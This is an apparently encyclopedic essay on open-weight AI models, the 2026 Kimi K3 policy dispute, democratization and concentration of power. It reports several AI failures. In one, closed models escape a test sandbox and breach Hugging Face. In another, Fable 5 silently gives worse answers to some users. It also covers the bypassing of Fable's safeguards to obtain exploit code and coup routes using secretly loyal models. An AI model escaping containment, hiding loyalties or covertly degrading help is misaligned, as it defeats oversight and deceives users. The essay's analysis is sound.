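# Open weights as a safeguard against concentrated power over AI

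## Open weights, closed models and the dispute of 2026

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and run it. Some people believe on principle that developers of advanced AI should publish their weights, because otherwise a few companies or states will control the technology. Opponents, including some of the companies building the most capable models, think that publication gives dangerous abilities to anyone who wants them and cannot be undone. In July 2026 this long-running disagreement became a policy fight in Washington, after a Chinese company announced an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones and US officials began discussing restrictions.

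### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer trains a language model by running text through it and repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good enough. Those numbers are the weights, also called parameters, and once training ends they are simply data in files. Kimi K3, the Chinese model in question, has about 2.8 trillion of them. The programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on an external hard drive. Running the model is much harder than storing it because the weights have to sit in the memory of powerful chips. Most people who use K3 will probably go through a firm that hosts it, and any firm with the hardware can do so.

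Anyone with the weights can also study the model's internals and change them. Further training can teach the model a new language or a company's product catalogue, but it can also weaken or remove the refusals that the developer trained in. The developer cannot see any of this. The companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of publishing weights, acknowledged that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

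A closed developer keeps its model's weights and sells access to the model. Users send their requests to the developer's servers, so it can monitor what they ask, block their accounts, change the model overnight or withdraw it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the closed developer Anthropic, has argued that a company which releases weights loses the ability to revoke access, update safety guardrails or prevent misuse. Supporters of open weights object to closed models because they give companies these powers, since a company that can cut off criminals can also cut off other customers, its critics or entire countries.

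Both sides can find support in an incident from July 2026. Closed models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, when Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack logs, the commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so the company used open-weight models that it could run itself instead.

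A developer cannot take back a model it has published, but it can keep the next generation closed. It can also attach licence terms to what it releases. Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind K3, attached terms to its previous model, K2. Willison quotes a clause requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Large companies will comply with a clause like that, but people who want the model for a crime will ignore it.

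Open source, as usually defined, requires information about the training data as well as open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe. A few developers go further, and The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, lists the Olmo models from the research institute Ai2 as fully open.

Distillation is the training of one model on another model's outputs. A closed developer has to sell outputs to earn anything, and a competitor who collects enough of them can train a cheaper model that behaves much like the original, without needing its weights.

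### The camps and their interests

The closed labs are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. Their business is selling access to models that only they hold. OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest cases, though OpenAI has also released an open-weight model. Google mostly fits the description too. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so cheap open-weight competitors threatened their margins at a particularly bad time.

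The companies that publish their strongest weights are currently mostly Chinese: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models, and Z.AI. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* offers a practical reason for Moonshot to give away an expensive product. Three days after launching K3, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A firm that cannot serve its existing customers loses less by letting others serve them, and its model spreads further.

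Chip makers and cloud companies gain when models are plentiful, whoever made them. Nvidia sells the processors that most of these models run on, and Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider adoption of AI through open weights increases Nvidia's sales. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Companies that build products on cheap models have a similar interest. Airbnb, for instance, runs its customer service agent on Qwen.

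The remaining advocates are non-profits and academics, such as Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, the research group EleutherAI and many university researchers. They do not depend on selling chips or access to a frontier model, but they do have something at stake. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study open-weight models far more freely than closed ones.

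Axios observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. This raises the question of whether a supporter's case is principled, meaning that the supporter would keep to it even when it costs them money. Nvidia's support is weak evidence either way, because openness also helps it sell chips and nothing in the July dispute forced it to choose between the two. Moonshot would face the test if it had the best model in the world and could charge whatever it liked for sole access. A closed lab could take the test now by putting its best weights online. Companies that warn about open weights face a similar question, which is whether they would keep warning if they made their money from them.

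Knowing people's motives for making an argument helps in guessing who will still make it once the incentives change, which matters a great deal when deciding whom to sign an agreement with. Those motives don't determine whether the argument is correct, so Nvidia's profits are no reason to reject what its executives say about competition.

### July 2026

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model then available, and Moonshot said it rivalled the top products of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Fable. But Moonshot was not due to release the weights until 27 July. Until then, people outside the company could use K3 only through Moonshot's own service, as with a closed model. Most of the argument that followed took place before anyone could download the weights.

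On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) turned a product launch into a political dispute by reporting that parts of the US administration were again considering measures that would amount to a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Officials had considered several such measures the year before. One was to put Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. Another was an executive order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues wary of regulation had blocked all of these efforts, but some of them had since left. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, had already accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

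The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese model makers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The complaint was about distillation rather than open weights as such. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Fable through distillation, but in the same statement defended "legitimate" distillation as a vital part of open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted this as a deliberate distinction that would let the government act against Chinese firms without restricting open-weight models in general. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious, saying it was too early to tell whether Chinese developers had distilled his company's models.

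By 23 July the American industry had visibly split over Chinese open-weight models. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent weeks warning about them, while a group of US start-ups urged the White House not to restrict them. Also on 23 July, the British and American government institutes for AI testing published a joint evaluation of K3, which found it significantly less capable in cyberattack and defence than other frontier models.

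The industry letter followed on Friday 24 July. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, on grounds of competition and security. They did not mention China or Moonshot. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on a new personal X account. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, when *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) summarised the events.

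OpenAI's signature is surprising because days earlier its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". But the two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because signing didn't commit anyone to publish anything. Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

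On Monday 27 July, Moonshot published K3's weights on Hugging Face (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*), and Nvidia launched an alliance of companies to promote open models as tools for defending computer systems. The same day, Amodei replied to the letter in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that barring US businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping bad actors. Citing national security and misuse, he called instead for keeping powerful chips out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

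Amodei opposed a ban that would have helped his own company, which is some evidence that his position is principled. But the chip and distillation measures would also burden Anthropic's cheapest rivals, so his position as a whole is not clearly against the company's interest.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). It asked Washington to help create international tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The petition presented the idea of developers holding back together to the same officials shortly after Sacks's accusation against the closed labs, though it was not about open weights.

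### The outcome in Washington

On 4 August White House staff showed companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. It is voluntary, provides for a 30-day government review, and covers only closed models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the text expressly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. The review process therefore applied to the American closed labs but not to the Chinese open-weight models that had caused the alarm. Officials told the companies at the time that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in the Daily Signal's *SCOOP*.

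The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites New York Times sources who said that senior officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After an outcry from the technology industry, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

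In mid-November, US officials were still looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models and had discussed making US companies disclose that use publicly, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They had taken no punitive action against the Chinese developers.

Americans remain free to download Chinese weights, but the companies that publish them are finding it harder to train new models. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large-scale Chinese access to advanced US chips in overseas data centres. Anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access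 entirely. They also said that Z.AI had missed the planned date for its next flagship model, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation.

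## What democratizing AI means

Many supporters of open weights say publishing them democratizes AI. Closed labs also talk about sharing AI widely, and Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that companies using this language had four different aims. They might want more people to use AI, more people to help develop it, a wider distribution of the profits, or a wider say in how society governs it. Publishing weights does a lot for some of these aims and very little for others.

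People who talk about democratizing AI often don't make clear what goal they have in mind. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined how papers on language processing and machine learning use the word, and found that 75% gave no goal for democratization and 59% didn't explain what would bring it about. The stated goals were mainly wider access and use.

### Use, development, profits and governance

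Democratizing use means making AI easy for many people to use. Publishing weights helps because the developer can't cut anyone off later, but most users still need a simple interface and a firm to host the model. A closed company can supply both, so it can democratize use without publishing weights, although it may charge a lot for its best tools.

People can also benefit from a tool they don't use. Seger and colleagues give the example of drug-discovery software, which can also help people find toxins for chemical weapons. Few people outside pharmaceutical research have much use for it. If only approved laboratories ran it, everyone could still get the medicines it helped discover.

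Democratizing development means letting more people help to design and build AI. Publishing weights probably helps this aim most, because outsiders can adapt the model to needs that its developer overlooked and search for flaws that the developer missed. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion, argued in 2022 that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam "besides the Vietnamese". Weights alone don't let outsiders take part in the original training, which takes data, computing power and organisation. Seger and colleagues point to BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 volunteers built over a year with French government funding. It works in 46 languages.

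Democratizing AI can also mean sharing its profits widely. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said in 2021 that it would be a failure if most of the value from AI went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. In its July 2026 open letter, Microsoft argued that open weights prevent this because competition between the many firms building on them spreads the gains. That is plausible for firms that can build on a model and for their customers, but open weights do not compensate people who lose work to a free model, such as translators.

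Seger and colleagues list several ways to share profits from AI, including taxes, a universal basic income and the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which AI companies would bind themselves to donate part of any extremely large profits, such as those above 1% of world economic output. None of these requires open weights. Publishing the weights could leave less to redistribute because it lowers the developer's profits, though buyers would keep some of the difference through lower prices.

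Democratizing governance means spreading influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI is built, used and shared. Legislatures can do this, as can citizens' assemblies, in which a group chosen by lot hears from experts and makes recommendations. Publishing weights gives each person who downloads them control over their own copy. They can keep an old version running or remove its refusals, but they get no say over what other people do with theirs. Rules for how people use AI concern everyone, including those who don't use it.

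In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue that AI isn't effectively democratized without democratic governance. They see a promising start in two experiments in public consultation, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI. Meta has published the weights of many of its models and Anthropic has kept its models' weights private, so a company's policy on weights doesn't determine whether it consults the public.

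### A farmer, a university and a licence

Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. This is an excellent example of democratized use. The farmers had no part in developing the model and have no say in AI governance, though they may not want either.

The leaf-disease app is weaker support for publishing the most capable models. A program that recognises leaf disease is of little use to a criminal, and a closed company could have sold the farmers a locked app that also worked offline. With open weights, however, local developers can build such a tool without asking anyone's permission, and no supplier can withdraw it.

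According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and open weights let groups with far less money study and build on them. Researchers at a university that can't afford to train such a model can teach a published one a neglected language, or test whether its safety training survives modification. They take part in development, but only from the point where the original developer stopped. They can't choose what goes into the next model, and if the developer keeps that one closed, they are left working on an ageing one. A public model would give them a more secure position, and Mozilla reports that a Swiss consortium has already trained one on public supercomputers and released the training data and code along with the weights.

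Under the standard definition of open source, which Mozilla reproduces, a licence may not discriminate against any field of endeavour. A free model whose licence forbids some uses, such as weapons or surveillance, would not qualify, even if its developer released everything else. The definition protects access, but whether a restriction is democratic depends on who chose it. If a company's lawyers wrote the list of forbidden uses, the public has less access and no more control than before.

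But restrictions can also come from the people affected. A broadcaster in New Zealand's far north is developing speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, and its licence lets the communities that supplied the recordings keep control of them. Dropping that condition would give outsiders more access and the Māori speakers less control. I expect most people who care about democratizing AI would side with the speakers, which suggests that they want more than access.

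### When voters want less access

Equating democracy with access is hardest to defend when an elected legislature votes to restrict the release of model weights. Polls suggest that such a vote is plausible. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compiles five national surveys from 2026, each of which found a majority unhappy with the pace of AI.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
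|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Companies should stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
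| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The wording seems to matter a good deal. CBS and Quinnipiac asked similar questions about a week apart and got results that differed by 22 points, probably in part because Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a slowdown that would last only until someone had evaluated the systems. None of the five questions mentioned weights. Someone could want companies to build new models more slowly and still want the weights of existing ones published.

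Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) is more relevant. In June, 80% of respondents supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. That is easy to agree with, since most disputes are about whether a system does pose a risk. A more informative question was who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. The government got 49% and the companies 16%, with the rest unsure. Only 9% thought that the industry's own proposals for regulation mainly protected the public, while 43% thought that they mainly served the companies.

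These views may not be very firm. In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Many Americans also want their country to stay ahead. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI, and another 34% thought it somewhat important. But when a Fox News poll made voters choose, 8 in 10 preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The same voters agreed much less about who should regulate AI.

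Congress has considered both blocking the release of some AI models and promoting open-source ones. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to let the government stop the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had not yet published a text. That month Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (The Star, 2026). So a legislature may well choose openness, in which case access and democratic control would favour the same policy.

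Suppose instead that the blocking bill passed and officials used it to stop a developer from publishing its weights. Fewer people could use the model or build on it, but elected representatives would have granted the power to block it, and voters could later get the law changed. Seger and colleagues think that governance takes precedence here. People approve of "democratizing" things because the word suggests that the public would choose the result, and in this case the public's representatives chose to let officials block publication. Societies already restrict some medicines and hazardous laboratories on the same basis. Seger and colleagues therefore suggest that people who only mean access should say "broad accessibility".

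One of the paper's five authors worked at Google DeepMind, which keeps its strongest models closed, but the point about language still seems right to me. It doesn't follow that the legislature's decision was good. A supporter of open weights could answer that democracies protect some freedoms from majorities, such as the freedom to publish, and that sharing a model should be among them. That is a serious argument, but it rests on liberty, and the supporter has to explain why weights deserve the same protection as a newspaper. The supporter could also point out that Congress represents only Americans, so a ban it passed might deprive a Kenyan university of a model without anyone in Kenya having a vote.

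### Publishing as a decision for everyone

The same complaint applies to a company that publishes its model's weights. Nobody outside Moonshot had a vote on whether to release Kimi K3. The decision also binds later governments, because a legislature can order a developer to withdraw a closed model but can't withdraw one that thousands of people have already saved. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that developers should weigh the costs and benefits of each release rather than commit in advance to publishing everything they make.

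Releasing a model's weights adds little risk if comparable weights are already online. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that a release should be judged by the difference it makes. The first developer to publish weights with a dangerous ability therefore decides for everyone else whether that ability becomes available.

This gets worse as the number of capable developers grows. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of agents, any of whom could take a step that affects everyone. Each wants only the common good but may overestimate or underestimate the step's value. If the step is harmful, an agent who overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial will take it, even if the group's average estimate is correct.

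Suppose that *n* developers have similar models, that publishing one would do more harm than good, and that each developer has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all of them get it right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1, a lone developer publishes by mistake 10% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one does is about 41%, and with ten it is about 65%. For ten developers to have only a 10% chance, each could be wrong only about 1% of the time.

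The calculation assumes that the developers' errors are independent, which they probably aren't. AI companies read the same research, run many of the same tests and hire each other's staff, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the chance would stay at 10% however many developers there were. If their errors are partly shared, a realistic figure is somewhere between 10% and 65%. However, people outside the companies can also publish weights. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week.

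Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should hold back, for example by obeying existing laws or accepting a majority vote. With ten developers and independent errors, the chance that six or more wrongly favour release is about 1 in 6,800, although shared errors would weaken this protection too. Who should vote is less clear, because a ballot among the developers would leave out nearly everyone the release affects, along with anyone who chose not to build such a model because they thought it a bad idea. National laws don't fully solve the problem either. A US law against publishing would not have bound Moonshot in Beijing, so the most permissive country could decide for the rest.

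### The case against leaving it to the closed labs

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that developers who know they might be wrong can avoid the curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In a simple example from Bostrom and colleagues, an agent deciding alone should go ahead if its estimate of the action's value is positive, but one of four agents should do so only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. This works if every developer is that careful, but a company competing for customers has reasons not to be.

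Supporters of open weights can also appeal to history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their principle might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents about the Vietnam War, because most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They concede that such restraint may not have made the past better overall, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes much further. I don't think the comparison fully holds. Ellsberg gave the public information about what its government was doing. People can study weights too, but they can also use them as a tool, for example to attack a hospital's computers.

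A better reply is that withholding is also a decision by a few companies. In the model, a beneficial release is almost certain to happen, because if some agents are too cautious, another will go ahead. But this also assumes that their errors are independent. Closed labs all earn money from exclusive access, so they may all overrate the dangers of publishing, and then nobody corrects the mistake. A lab can't take back weights it has published, while one that withholds them can still publish later. But the delay harms people who had no part in the decision.

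People may also need access to a technology before they can contest how others govern it. Bostrom and colleagues describe how staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. The staff thought secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. Researchers who can't examine an AI model have to rely largely on what its developer tells them, and so do the legislators they advise.

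I think this supports giving access to a wide range of independent researchers, but it doesn't show that everyone must have it. Seger and colleagues describe intermediate arrangements, such as letting approved outsiders study a model on the developer's servers. But the company can usually withdraw such access unless the law requires otherwise.

Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, raised much the same problem after Amodei called in September for a slower pace of AI development. Amodei proposed that frontier developers let outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, work inside their offices with access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors embedded in banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that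 backing to depend on the company's money or end up applying for jobs there. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that it was not enough to delay Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. He thinks the industry should not design its own regulation.

Karpf's question about who should set the pace applies equally to companies that publish their models' weights. Moonshot can speed up everyone else's work by releasing a model, and it is no more accountable to the public than Anthropic is. Karpf wants governments to enforce the pace, which is consistent with the polls. Some supporters of open weights would reject that answer too, because a government that can block a dangerous model could also block one that only weakens the government's own control.

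## Concentration of power and the argument that open weights prevent it

Some supporters of open weights trust neither the AI companies nor the governments that might restrain them. Their case is the anti-concentration argument, which they rarely set out step by step. It needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI gives great power to whoever controls it.
2. Unless developers publish weights, only a few people will control it.
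3. Publishing weights spreads that power.
4. The power is safer, or more just, when many people hold it than when a few do.
5. No other remedy is as dependable.

Someone who fears concentrated power can still oppose open weights. Open-weight models might arrive too late, or need too much hardware, to spread much power. They might help attackers more than defenders, or antitrust law and publicly funded models might be better at preventing concentrated power. The phrase "safer, or more just" covers two separate claims, one about how much harm is likely and one about how people should relate to each other. The claim about justice can be true even if the claim about harm is false.

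### Four kinds of power

Concentration of power means that so few people control AI, or what AI makes possible, that others can't restrain them. The number that counts as too few depends on the kind of power.

Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing many customers. Three or four suppliers that really compete may be enough to prevent it.

A company can also have power over users who depend on its service, even if it has rivals. A hospital that has spent two years building its systems around one model can't switch quickly, so the supplier can change the model and expect the hospital to put up with it. Microsoft's July letter, backed by other companies, raises this concern when it says that customers don't want to be locked into one provider or lose the knowledge they build up over time.

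Developers also have power over a model's answers. If hundreds of millions of people ask the same model about history, religion and elections, its developer shapes what they read by training it to give some answers and withhold others. Users may never notice, and a competing model helps only if its answers are different.

Political or military power is the most serious kind. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a state today needs many people to cooperate, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and a coup can fail because they refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove that check:

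- **Obedient AI workers.** Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone inside a developer could train a model to behave normally in tests while secretly serving that person. The loyalty could spread if an army adopted the model or the developer used it to build later ones.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could be the only one with AI that is extremely good at cyberattack, weapons design, persuasion or strategy. This becomes more likely if a developer uses its own models to speed up its research and pulls far ahead.

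Publishing weights most directly addresses exclusive access. It does much less about obedient AI workers, because a university with a copy of the same model can't stop a general who commands thousands of armed robots. Outsiders could search published weights for secret loyalties, but these may be hard to find, and an army would probably use an unpublished version.

Competition may be a good remedy for high prices, but it would offer little protection if three competing companies could each overthrow a government.

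### Freedom and the kindly master

The claim that widely held power is more just rests on an idea of freedom developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit and called republican after the Roman republic. It differs from the common view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains the difference with the example of slaves whose master is allowed to whip them whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. On the common view, these slaves are fairly free. A slave who learns to read the master's moods and stay on his good side becomes freer still, which seems absurd.

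Pettit answers that the slaves are unfree because the master has this power, whether or not he uses it. People are free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". Domination means being subject to someone with that capacity. In 1769 the English writer Joseph Priestley likewise argued that if the people of England could make the lightly governed American colonists pay one penny, they could make them pay their last.

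Power can be arbitrary without being random, since a master with predictable habits is still a master. Not every use of discretion is arbitrary, however. The US Federal Reserve has a lot of discretion, but it answers for how it pursues the goals that Congress set. Philosophers have proposed two main tests. On the procedural test, power isn't arbitrary if effective rules reliably control it and everyone concerned knows those rules. On the democratic test, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, at least indirectly. Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can frustrate her without dominating her, because he is following her instructions.

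A closed developer can weaken, change or withdraw a model its customers rely on, so it has some of this power over them even if it treats them well. How much power it has depends on how easily they can leave. A customer who can switch to an equally good model tomorrow has little to fear, which is one reason market power matters for freedom as well as prices. Republicans also care about how people behave when they can't leave. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, free people can deal with each other "without fear or deference". A researcher who avoids criticising a lab in order to keep access to its model has lost some of that freedom, even if the lab would never have retaliated.

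### Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5

Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June 2026. If someone asked for help with a cyberattack, the system passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notified the user. But Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, which reports its safety tests, that Fable would give weaker help with building frontier AI models without notifying the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, pointed out that people could receive a deliberately worse answer without knowing it.

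Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, quoted the original wording in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The limits applied to requests such as how to build systems for training a large model or design AI chips. Anthropic planned to enforce them by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or slightly adjusting its weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

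Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Critics thought the company was protecting its lead. Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, who worked at a think tank before joining OpenAI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

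Anthropic apologised the next day for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible. The limits stayed in place, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, says that requests flagged as frontier AI development now go to an Opus model, as with the other safeguards. Willison (2026) welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely.

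*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the secrecy a serious mistake but argues that Anthropic had legitimate, if partly commercial, reasons not to want others building frontier models with Fable. This is reasonable because companies don't normally have to help their competitors, and a shop that refuses to serve someone doesn't dominate them if there is a similar shop next door.

The secrecy is harder to defend. The policy was public, but nobody could tell when Anthropic was applying it to them. A researcher who got a bad answer couldn't know whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened it, so they couldn't contest a wrong decision or tell when to try another model. The policy therefore did badly on the procedural test, and it failed the democratic one because the affected researchers had no say. Making the limits visible fixed much of the procedural problem but gave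 the researchers no more control.

The quick reversal shows that Anthropic was under some restraint, probably from its reputation and the risk of losing customers. But critics could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, and they depended on the company choosing to listen. Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, thinks in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the company's real mistake was to assume that the decision was its to make. Konwinski grants that many people who run frontier labs are thoughtful but adds that "good intentions are not a governance system".

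### The directive of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only selected partners had access to it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied even to foreigners in the United States, including the company's employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

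The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models. Several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the directive kept people from using Fable while the ability that had alarmed the government remained available in other models.

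The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to new models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research. Some of these promises continued earlier work, and nothing published shows that the government demanded them in return for lifting the controls, but a company has good reason to please officials who can shut down its main product with a letter.

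In this case the government had power over Anthropic, and Anthropic had power over its customers, so a customer could lose access to the model without having done anything wrong.

Republicans can accept some government power to block a model. Pettit thinks officials can have discretion if they give public reasons for their decisions, everyone affected has an equal opportunity to contest them, and an impartial body hears the objections. The directive did badly on all three conditions. It gave no specific reasons, and most of the foreigners it shut out have no say in American politics. Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception* points out that US export control law exempts such decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging a government action in court.

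The same essay considers the best defence of the directive, which comes from John Locke. Legislatures are slow and can't foresee every emergency, so someone must be able to act without a law that provides for it, for example by pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading. But Locke also warned that good rulers who use such powers wisely are dangerous, because worse rulers will cite their actions as precedent. Anthropic's position was close to the republican one. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

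If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the directive would have come too late, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware could have kept using Fable. For many supporters, this is the main attraction of open weights. But Anthropic couldn't have added its new safeguard to those copies, even if the Amazon researchers had found something truly dangerous.

### Does advanced AI confer great power?

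The strongest public evidence that control of advanced AI confers power comes from closed labs. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so it gave access only to selected partners. A group with sole control of such a system could break into computers that others can't defend. Konwinski compares AI to railways, oil and electricity, which changed who could take part in the economy and who became powerful.

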